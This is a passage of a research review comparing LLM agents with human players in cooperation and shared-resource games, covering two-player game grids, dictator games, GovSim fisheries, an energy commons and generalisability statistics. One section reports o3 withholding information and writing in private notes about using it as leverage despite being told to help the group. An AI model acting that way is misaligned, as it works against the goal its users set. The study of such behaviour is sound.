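The human results come from *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. In it, 541 visitors played on tablets for 13 to 18 rounds, with a new partner and new payoffs each round. Their points earned them tickets in a lottery for four €50 vouchers. They made 8,366 decisions, or about 69 per game.

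If both players cooperate, each earns 10 points, and if both defect, each earns 5. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. S runs from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. Apart from 21 borderline cases, the games fall into four types of 25 each.

| Type | Payoffs | Example | What pays best | People cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Game | S above 5, T below 10 | S = 8, T = 6 | Cooperating, whatever the partner does | 80% |
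| Stag Hunt | S below 5, T below 10 | S = 2, T = 7 | Doing the same as the partner | 46% |
| Snowdrift | S above 5, T above 10 | S = 7, T = 13 | Doing the opposite of the partner | 40% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | S below 5, T above 10 | S = 2, T = 13 | Defecting, whatever the partner does | 29% |

The Harmony Game isn't a dilemma, yet people defected in one decision out of five. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues explain this by sorting the players into five types. The largest group, which they call envious (30%), cooperated only if S was at least as high as T, so that they could never finish behind their partner. Pessimists (21%) cooperated when S was above 5, which protects against the worst outcome. Optimists (20%) cooperated when T was below 10, because mutual cooperation then pays the most. Another 17% nearly always cooperated, and 12% chose more or less at random.

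If everyone followed their type's rule exactly, cooperation would be 87% in the Harmony Game, 43% in Stag Hunt, 44% in Snowdrift and 23% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, close to what people did. The human average therefore combines several rules. Llama had no persona and no memory of earlier games, so it provided no individual players to compare with these types.

### From a single letter to a checked argument

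Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran each game 20 times per model and tried four ways of obtaining an answer:

1. The model replies with only the letter of its choice. Llama's cooperation looked almost random across the grid.
2. The model writes a long answer, and Qwen picks out the choice. Llama began to cooperate more in the Harmony Game.
3. The prompt also tells the model to group the four possible outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs before deciding. Llama now cooperated more where S was at least T, and less where T was above 10.
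4. Qwen also checks the long answer for wrong arithmetic, misread rules and a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning. If the answer fails, the model plays that game again. Llama's pattern now came closest to the human one.

When retries stopped reducing the number of failures in a game, the software switched off the checker for that game. This left up to a quarter of the answers in some games unchecked.

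The other models reacted differently to the same changes. Qwen's choices followed a pattern even with single-letter answers, whereas Mistral's followed one only when the prompt guided its reasoning. The table shows the results from the full procedure and includes the self-interested equilibrium as a second reference point.

| | Average cooperation | Mean squared difference from people | Correlation with people | Mean squared difference from equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
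|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | – | – | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.568 | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 0.722 | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |

Across individual games, Llama followed people most closely, while Qwen followed the equilibrium. Average cooperation alone would not have been enough to identify Llama as the most human-like model, because Llama was 8 points below people and Qwen was 9 points above, nearly the same distance.

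Llama's mean squared difference of 0.031 corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points in a single game. Part of that gap is noise, because the comparison uses 20 answers from Llama and about 69 from people. Chance could account for up to 0.016 of the 0.031, which would leave a real gap of at least 12 points. Llama therefore predicts people's answers better than the equilibrium does, but not precisely.

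### A real disposition or a fitted procedure?

One reading is that better extraction reveals how Llama is disposed to play. When a model gets its sums wrong, its choices don't clearly show a preference, and the guided prompt contains no advice to cooperate or information about what people did. The same procedure left Qwen close to the equilibrium and Mistral close to neither the equilibrium nor the human pattern, so it doesn't push every model towards human play.

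The other reading is that researchers who could see the human results fitted the procedure to them. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried several versions of the guided prompt and of the checker, and kept those that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least T. They argue that cooperating is the only sensible choice in those games, but it also pays best in six Harmony Games where S is below T. The line S = T marks where envious people stop cooperating, not where self-interest stops favouring cooperation, and it is the clearest boundary in the human data.

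This tuning covered only 21 of the 121 games and doesn't explain why Llama cooperated less when T was above 10. The checker's prompt could have reinforced that tendency. It contains three examples of good reasoning. Two end in cooperation with S above T, and one ends in defection with T at 15. However, Llama already showed both features before the researchers added the checker, so the examples can only have strengthened them.

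The guided prompt may have helped to create the edge at S = T. With S = 8 and T = 6, cooperating brings 10 or 8 points and defecting brings 6 or 5, so cooperation is obviously better once the model groups the outcomes by its own choice. With S = 6 and T = 9, cooperating brings 10 or 6 and defecting brings 9 or 5. These ranges overlap, so the model has to compare the outcomes separately for each choice the partner could make. Llama may therefore change its behaviour at the same line as people because the comparison gets harder, not to avoid scoring less than its partner.

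The models had often defected to beat the other player, including in Harmony Games. To discourage this envy, the researchers added a statement to the instructions that the difference in points had no effect on the prize. They treated the envy as a misunderstanding, although the largest group of people behaved in much the same way. They also replaced the lottery tickets with €10 per point. Llama and the festival visitors therefore played games with the same payoff tables but different instructions and incentives.

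A checker can also change the measured cooperation rate without any change in the model. Suppose a share p of a model's answers cooperate, and the checker accepts a share a of those and a share b of the rest. The measured rate is

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose half of a model's answers cooperate, and a checker for sound reasoning accepts 40% of the cooperative answers and 80% of the others. Measured cooperation then falls from 50% to 33%. The human data had no such filter and kept participants who seemed to choose at random.

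It is unclear from the evidence how much of the resemblance comes from Llama and how much from the procedure. But the evidence does show that a model's cooperativeness depends on how it answers, since an agent that replies with one letter behaves differently from one that reasons first.

Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of Gao and Raffo's Prisoner's Dilemma, even with shuffled partners, but here it followed the equilibrium closely, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. Their game lasted 100 rounds, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Gao and Raffo also used neutral colour labels and instructed their models to avoid explicit game theory, but the models still did not respond to shuffling as people do, so better wording is not always enough.

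### Predictions for games that people hadn't played

To test Llama on games without human results, Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended S and T to run from 0 to 20. This added 320 new games. They then preregistered a design for a human experiment, which fixes the comparison before anyone sees the data. Neither the researchers' tuning nor the model's memory can draw on results that don't exist yet. In some of the new games, the predictions differ sharply:

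| New game | Equilibrium cooperation | Llama's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| S = 3, T = 1 | 100% | Close to random |
| S = 12, T = 16 | 54% | Low |
| S = 18, T = 15 | 72% | High |

If people play these games as Llama did, overfitting to the original grid is unlikely to explain the original match between them. If they don't, that match probably depended on the grid. Either result would apply only to Llama with this prompt and checker, and even a match on these games wouldn't show that Llama reasons as people do.

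The equilibrium is also a weak model to compare against, since it already fitted people's behaviour poorly. The five human types would provide a stronger comparison. For S = 3 and T = 1, their rules predict 73% cooperation, which differs from both predictions in the table.

In the late November 2025 revision of their article, Cera Palatsi and colleagues left the human experiment to future work.

### Personas and framing in the dictator game

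In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, had GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families play 10,000 trials each. Every trial gave the agent a random persona, including age, sex, education and a Myers–Briggs personality type. The prompt also described the recipient as a friend, a stranger the agent would meet afterwards, or a stranger it would never meet. In some trials the agent could take money from the recipient as well as give it.

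Ma then checked whether each factor shifted giving in the direction that earlier studies had found in people. Counting the results for the ten models gives:

| Factors | In the human direction | In the opposite direction | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, later meeting, option to take | 21 of 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Four personality traits | 21 of 40 | 1 | 18 |
| Age, education, sex, marriage | 11 of 40 | 3 | 26 |
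| Amount of money at stake | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |

The models responded more consistently to the social situation than to the persona. The prospect of meeting the recipient raised giving in eight of the ten models. Llama 3.1 405B matched people on 10 of the 12 factors for which human studies agree on a direction, but GPT-4o matched on only two, the prospect of meeting and the option to take. Ma also had the models predict what a person with a given profile would do, instead of playing as that person. This change in the prompt raised GPT-4o's matches from two factors to four.

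These counts cover only the direction of each effect, not its size. Letting players take as well as give can also lower average giving simply because amounts can then be negative.

The missing effects are harder to interpret because Ma, too, filtered the answers, keeping only trials in which the model had calculated both players' payoffs correctly. That left 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. With 535 usable trials, the study could easily have missed a real effect in Qwen. The filter may also have kept a disproportionate share of transfers whose payoffs are easy to calculate, such as giving nothing.

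Most of the models gave either nothing or half. People also favour round shares, but their choices are more spread out. In a meta-analysis that Ma cites, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. Ma concludes that giving a model a human-like identity doesn't produce human-like behaviour, and warns that the human studies come mostly from rich Western countries.

Newer models also differ from one another. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten leading models in both games. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, which is a reason to offer more than in the dictator game, but only five models did. Four models were consistently more generous than people.

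### The orchard's description as part of the test

A prompt change that alters a model's behaviour is a problem for a comparison only if it shouldn't have mattered. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the situation from changes to how the software presents it. Making the recipient a friend changes the situation, and people give more to friends too. Rewriting the instructions in moral language doesn't change the payoffs, but it raised cooperation in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma. If a finding disappears when only the presentation changes, Ye and colleagues recommend reporting it as sensitive to the interface.

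The orchard's resilience score likewise measured GPT-4 together with its prompts and the coordinate-based description of the trees. The software could instead have written "Tree 3 has one apple left, and the tree will die if someone picks it", with the trees, the bot and the shocks unchanged. If the agents then left the apple on the tree, the original description would have caused much of their apparent failure to cooperate.

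The researchers could test this by writing several accurate descriptions and keeping every one that lets GPT-4 answer simple questions about the trees. They should make this selection before looking at any resilience scores, because choosing the description that makes the agents most human-like would repeat the tuning problem. They could then report the full range of scores. If people averaged 0.85 and the agents scored between 0.40 and 0.60 across five descriptions, wording would be unlikely to explain the gap. If the agents' scores ran from 0.40 to 0.83, the published gap would mostly reflect which description the team used.

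## Other shared-resource tests and newer models

GovSim and four later commons tests give some idea of whether LLM agents also overharvest outside the orchard, and whether later models do too. These tests had no human players, so they measure agents by survival or against a calculated optimum.

### GovSim's lake, rich and poor

In GovSim's fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below five tons. If each agent takes ten tons a month, each catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20 tons.

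Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models five times in each of three scenarios. Of the 12 models in their main results, only four kept a resource going for the full year in any run. GPT-4o did so in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4 in 6 and Qwen 110B in 3. Most of the others emptied the resource in the first month. The agents harvest before they talk, so these groups had no chance to negotiate first. The order of the best models is uncertain because, with only 15 runs, GPT-4o's true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

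GPT-4's six successes in GovSim weaken a general claim based on the orchard, because GovSim's architecture also follows Generative Agents. The results may differ because GovSim gives agents the stock as a number, whereas agents in the orchard have to work it out from coordinates. GovSim also has no bot or shocks.

A separate test did add a greedy player. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit, and the equality score fell from 94 to 31. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches, which isn't possible with the orchard's bot.

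A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harsher version of the lake. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The table shows the results of 40 runs per lake.

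| Lake's capacity | Sustainable harvest at the end (the group needs 35) | Someone survived all 12 rounds | All 12 rounds played and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 20% | 0% |

The 72.5% doesn't show that newer models manage a commons better than GPT-4o did, because it averages eight models on fishing alone, the easiest of the original scenarios. Agents are also told they need seven units, which gives them an obvious target below the sustainable ten. In the poorest lake, fishing can't feed all five agents, so starvation there isn't evidence of greed. The middle lake is more informative because all five could have survived by saving enough in the early rounds, but this happened in only 2 of 40 runs.

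Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the poorest lake, 2.5% of runs with laws ended without anyone starving. Extended reasoning raised that share to 27.5%, but in all eleven of those runs the agents had expelled members, which Rehm's measure doesn't count as starvation. Starting with a stocked treasury also raised the share to 27.5%, and ten of those eleven groups kept all five members. The same survival rate can therefore result from sharing or from expulsion.

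Agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves depended heavily on wording. When Rehm asked them to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake that couldn't feed everyone, 91% approved after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading one about self-interest.

### An energy reserve that lasts until it is scarce

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, measured how scarcity changes agents' behaviour. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each manage a household's electricity. Every night the four households together need 11 kWh more than they generate. They can draw it from a shared reserve, switch off some appliances, or fall back on the power grid. Each agent is prompted to keep its own household running and warned that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity.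 The agents can't talk to each other or see what the others took.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. With stock S, capacity K and regrowth rate r, it regrows each day by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

Regrowth peaks at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied only r, setting this peak above, equal to or below the 11 kWh of demand. They scored each run by its reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

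They also calculated the optimum for a planner managing all four households together, and the equilibrium when each household acts in its own interest, which they call open access. Households lose one point for each kWh they take from the grid and half a point for each kWh they switch off. A discount factor determines how much future losses count. With a factor of 0.95, a point lost ten rounds from now counts 60% as much as one lost today, and with 0.90 it counts 35%.

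| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Open access, factor 0.95 | Open access, factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover demand and overused it when regrowth couldn't. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied it. With a factor of 0.95, the gap was zero in every condition for both the planner and selfish households, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why the agents drained the reserve. The agents' gaps look more like those of selfish households that care less about the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that poor planning, a weak grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce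 the same pattern.

They call the agents' behaviour self-defeating, but this is clearer for some models than for others. In the scarcest condition, keeping the reserve half full means switching off about 1.8 kWh of use per round, which loses about 22 points over the 24 rounds played. After draining the reserve, Gemini groups lost about 40 points to grid power and Grok groups 28, so both would have lost less by keeping it half full. GPT groups lost 17, plus the points for anything they had switched off, so they may have done about as well as they would have with restraint. But they were left with an empty reserve, and they didn't know that the game was about to end.

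These agents read the stock as a number, so the orchard's confusing coordinates can't be the only reason LLM agents overharvest. A researcher who tested only the first two conditions would have concluded that they don't overharvest at all. In InvestESG, the climate investment game, LLM agents were too generous instead.

### Too little harvesting can also be fatal

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied a fishery in which agents starve if they take too little. The agents are not told how effort turns into payoffs, so they have to learn this from their own results and those of others. They can punish one another by giving up some of their own payoff. Each round, they also propose and vote on a rule in plain language, which then guides everyone's next decisions.

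The researchers first simulated the fishery with simple rule-following programs. Altruistic groups, which started with low harvest limits, lasted longest when fish regrew slowly. When fish regrew quickly, mixed groups of altruistic and selfish programs did best, because their variety helped them find a good harvest level.

LLM agents only partly followed this pattern. The researchers gave them either altruistic starting beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish are plentiful. In the harsh fishery, altruistic groups of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer, but groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich fishery, mixed groups were not consistently best, and smaller models often survived longer with selfish beliefs because altruistic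 groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

In the rich fishery, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, compared with 2% for the starting beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its target and often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious rules, kept to them, and typically stopped at about 30 rounds. A run ends when the fish run out or the first agent starves, so a short survival time can result from taking too many fish or too few, and a researcher needs to see the harvests to tell which.

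Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from others' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only vote lasted 27 rounds, and those with selfish beliefs lasted 38, sometimes longer than groups with both features. Learning from others can harm the group when the most successful neighbour is overfishing.

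### From four agents to hundreds

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes large groups practical to test by asking a model for a strategy once instead of a decision every round. The model describes its strategy in words and then turns it into code, which plays the game. For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies under a collective instruction and 512 under a selfish one.

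In the commons game, each player takes either a modest share of the stock or twice as much. A full stock recovers completely each round if everyone takes the modest share, but is gone after one round if everyone takes double.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who copy the model and instruction of higher earners. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
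|---|---|---|
| Commons | 91% | 15% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. But group size also changes how much one player's choice matters. In the game with a shared stock, the regrowth formula implies that one greedy member of a group of four cuts a full stock by about 16% in the next round, whereas one in a group of 64 cuts it by less than 1%. The greedy player doubles its own take in both cases. In the public goods game, a contributor's return on each token falls from 1/2 of a token in a group of four to 1/32 in a group of 64. The welfare loss therefore comes at least partly from players having more reason to be selfish in larger groups, and doesn't show that models become less willing to cooperate as groups grow.

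The models differed even when agents did not copy one another. In groups of 64 that contained only collective strategies, Gemini reached just 50% of the possible welfare in the commons, while Claude and GPT did well. Gemini had been the most robust of the three in groups of four, so anyone who chose a model based on the small-group results would have chosen the wrong one for a large deployment.

### A gap that changes sign

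GPT-4 agents did worse than people in the orchard, but Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 was more cooperative than the median person in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both results can be true because the Prisoner's Dilemma requires only a willingness to cooperate, while the orchard also requires perception and foresight.

A small change to a game can reverse the gap between LLM agents and humans, as shuffling partners did for Phi Mini MoE in Gao and Raffo's experiment. Human results also depend on the game, as seen in the virtual forest.

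### Newer models in one-shot dilemmas

The gap may also depend on when the model came out. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which older LLMs were more forgiving than people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It also cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less and free-ride more.

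Their own experiments suggest that reasoning isn't the whole explanation. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, including the two that don't use reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

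However, the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation was a mistake by this standard, because it sometimes recognised the higher-scoring action but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. The change between generations may therefore reflect better play more than greater selfishness. To test for selfishness, researchers would have to use a prompt that doesn't specify a goal.

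Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The last column shows the average across all four games, on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation.

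| Arrangement | How it can support cooperation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | Players meet new partners and see a longer chain of past behaviour | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | Players meet new partners and see how each has behaved | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability, so they can retaliate | 59% |
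| Mediation | A mediator cooperates for those who delegate to it if everyone does, and otherwise defects for them | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments, such as 2 points from a defector to a cooperator | 80% |

With that contract, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating still earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. The agents had to propose and vote on the contracts and mediators themselves, so these results also depend on how well they could design them.

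In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, but reputation worked far less well than repetition. Agents with changing partners often worried about the other player's intentions, and information about earlier partners seemed to make things worse. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models spread, repetition, mediation and contracts all came close to full cooperation. Without any arrangement, the little cooperation there was disappeared as those models spread.

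This could explain why more capable models look better in GovSim but worse in one-shot games. A player who thinks ahead has selfish reasons to hold back in a commons with a long future, but the same skill leads to defection in a one-shot dilemma. The commons results partly support this. Higher reasoning effort cut Gemini's reserve gap in the scarcest energy condition from 0.455 to 0.102, but brought no reliable improvement for GPT or Grok.

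### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes the dilemma. Ten copies of a model each have two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. Agents can request and send pieces at no cost, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needs, answering every request and submitting finished tasks.

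The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why models fell short of this. To test cooperation, they automated the requests and left the model to decide what to send. To test competence, they automated the replies and left the model to request pieces and submit tasks. The table gives each result as a percentage of the program's score for five of the eight models.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
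|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work when others answered its requests, so a lack of skill doesn't easily explain its poor result. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's score. o3 held back information even though it was told to help the group, whereas the models in CoopEval defected when told to look after themselves.

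The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play it answered about 95% of requests, but its score dropped by two-thirds when the software made the requests. The software asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up with the volume. Checking which requests it left unanswered, and how many it had received, would help separate overload from unwillingness.

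General capability barely correlated with performance across the eight models (r = 0.16). But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini does show that a more capable model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company.

The newest models in these tests are mostly smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and they often ran with low reasoning effort. None of the tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would preserve a shared resource. Running those models on Rehm's middle lake and in the scarcest energy condition would be a good start, because earlier models usually failed there even though the resource could have lasted.

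## What the experiments share, and a design that could test a general claim

Testing the latest models would bring the evidence up to date. To support a claim about LLM agents and people in general, experiments also need to vary the games, the software around the models and the human participants. The table compares nine of the main experiments on these points.

| Experiment | Environments | Models | Architectures | Human populations | Held out |
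|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 1, with nine shock settings | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Virtual forest | 1 | None | None | 2 | Nothing |
| Public goods game in 16 cities | 1, with and without punishment | None | None | 16 | Nothing |
| 360 public goods conditions | 1 type of game | None | None | 1, recruited online | 40 conditions |
| Concordia Contest | 5 | 1 | 25, plus a baseline | None | 14 scenarios |
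| Networked Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, in four conditions | 9, but mostly 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Barcelona two-player games | 121 | 3 | 1, with four ways of answering | 1 | 320 games that people haven't played yet |
| GovSim | 3 stories with the same regrowth | 15 | 1 | None | Nothing |
| Fishery with voting on rules | 1, in a rich and a harsh version | Several | 1, with parts removed | None | Nothing |

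None of the nine experiments varied every factor. Only the orchard, the networked Prisoner's Dilemma and the Barcelona games compared people with LLM agents, and each used one human population. The Barcelona comparison comes closest to a general test, but it uses only one-shot, two-player games, so it can't show how people or LLM agents treat a resource that runs down.

Pooling the published results wouldn't fill the gaps. The orchard and the Concordia Contest differ in model, architecture, rules, partners and scoring, so we couldn't attribute a difference between their results to any one of these factors. Alsobay and colleagues raise the same objection to meta-analyses of human experiments, which combine studies that differ in unspecified ways.

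### Why more episodes don't widen a claim

Suppose a psychologist shows 200 people the same two photographs, one of a dog and one of a spider, and the spider frightens them more. Testing another 200 people would measure that difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show that spiders in general frighten people more than dogs do, because the dog in the photograph may look unusually friendly.

Psychologists call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* corrects it with a statistical model that treats both the people and the stimuli as random samples. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that researchers need this because they want conclusions about all the stimuli they could have shown, not only the ones they did. *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to tasks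 and research sites, and warns that ignoring this variation can greatly increase false positives.

AI evaluators have begun to make the same distinction. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The estimate for the wider set has a larger margin of error, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) similarly distinguishes getting similar numbers when an experiment is repeated from reaching similar conclusions when the set-up changes. Running more episodes in the orchard helps only with getting similar numbers on a repeat.

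Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, puts numbers on this. It divides the variation in a score among its sources, such as pupils, examiners and tasks, and then calculates how much error would remain with more of each. Let the gap be the human score minus the agents' score. If researchers test every architecture in every environment, the variance of the average gap is

σ²_E/n_E + σ²_A/n_A + σ²_EA/(n_E × n_A) + σ²_ε/n

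Here σ_E is how much the gap varies between environments, and σ_A is how much it varies between architectures. The interaction, σ_EA, is how much an architecture's effect depends on the environment. The last term covers chance differences between episodes of the same set-up. There are n_E environments and n_A architectures, and n is the total number of independent episodes. Repeated play by one group therefore adds less to n than the number of episodes it plays.

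A small example from Gao and Raffo shows these components, with two models instead of two architectures. The table shows how many more points the average person earned than each model over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over Llama 3.1 8B | −28 | −76 |
| Lead over Phi Mini MoE | +35 | −91 |

People did worse against both benchmarks when partners changed, which is an effect of the environment. Their lead over Llama fell by 48 points and their lead over Phi by 126, and the difference between those falls is the interaction. Someone who ran only the version with fixed partners would report that people outperform Phi. Each model's figure seems to come from a single run, so part of the pattern could be chance. However, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found signs of such an interaction. GPT-4o became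 more selfish as the researchers scaled down the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, while Mistral Large became less selfish.

To see what the formula implies, take invented standard deviations of 0.15 for environments and 0.10 for architectures, the interaction and episodes.

| Environments | Architectures | Episodes in total | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 0.207 |
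| 1 | 1 | 90 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 1 | 45 | 0.118 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 | 0.070 |
| 12 | 5 | 180 | 0.064 |

Doubling the number of episodes in one orchard barely reduces the error, and even an infinite number would leave it at 0.206. Spreading the original 45 episodes over nine environments and five architectures cuts the error by two thirds.

Running more episodes can make matters worse if the researcher reports the wrong margin of error. If the margin reflects only the variation between episodes, 45 episodes give a 95% margin of ±0.03. That margin is correct for a claim about this agent in this orchard, but as a range for the average gap across environments and architectures, it would contain the true value only about 11% of the time. With 90 episodes, this falls to 8%, because the range narrows around a number that may be far from the average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement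 Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same effect in simulations of benchmarks, where standard 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew.

Studies that use language models as judges have a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgements of AI systems' answers. When a single model does all the judging, adding questions can raise reliability only up to a ceiling, because the judge may favour some systems over others on every question. On one popular benchmark, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and one judge could not reach the conventional reliability standard of 0.8 however many questions it scored.

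Anand also found that changing the measurement could raise the ceiling. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each separately, one judge was enough. Better-designed games might similarly reduce σ_E, the variation between environments, if some of it comes from text descriptions that are clear in one game and confusing in another.

The example uses an invented value of 0.15 for σ_E because nobody can estimate σ_E from one environment. The gap of 0.3 in the orchard might be typical, or it might be an extreme case when the average gap across environments is zero. A few environments still give only a rough estimate. If the gaps in three environments have a standard deviation of 0.15, σ_E could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.94, assuming that gaps follow a bell curve. With twelve environments, the range is 0.11 to 0.25.

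The nine shock settings in the orchard give a little evidence about how much the gap varies. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues report that agents with messages stayed highly resilient in several of the intermediate settings and did badly mainly when shocks were both frequent and severe, so the gap varied even within one orchard. But all nine settings share the same trees, regrowth, bot and interface, so the gap probably varies less among them than it would between different games.

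Human populations add at least one more term, σ²_P/n_P. If the gap varies between populations with a standard deviation of 0.10, using a single population raises the error of the largest design in the table from 0.064 to 0.119. Using four would reduce it to 0.081.

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the claim. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated language-model ratings of learners' English. Averaged over four prompts and three models, the ratings had a reliability of 0.93 when generalised to capable models as a whole, and 0.98 when generalised only to those three models. A firm that will only use one architecture can likewise leave out σ_A, provided it makes no claim about other agents.

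### What a single environment can establish

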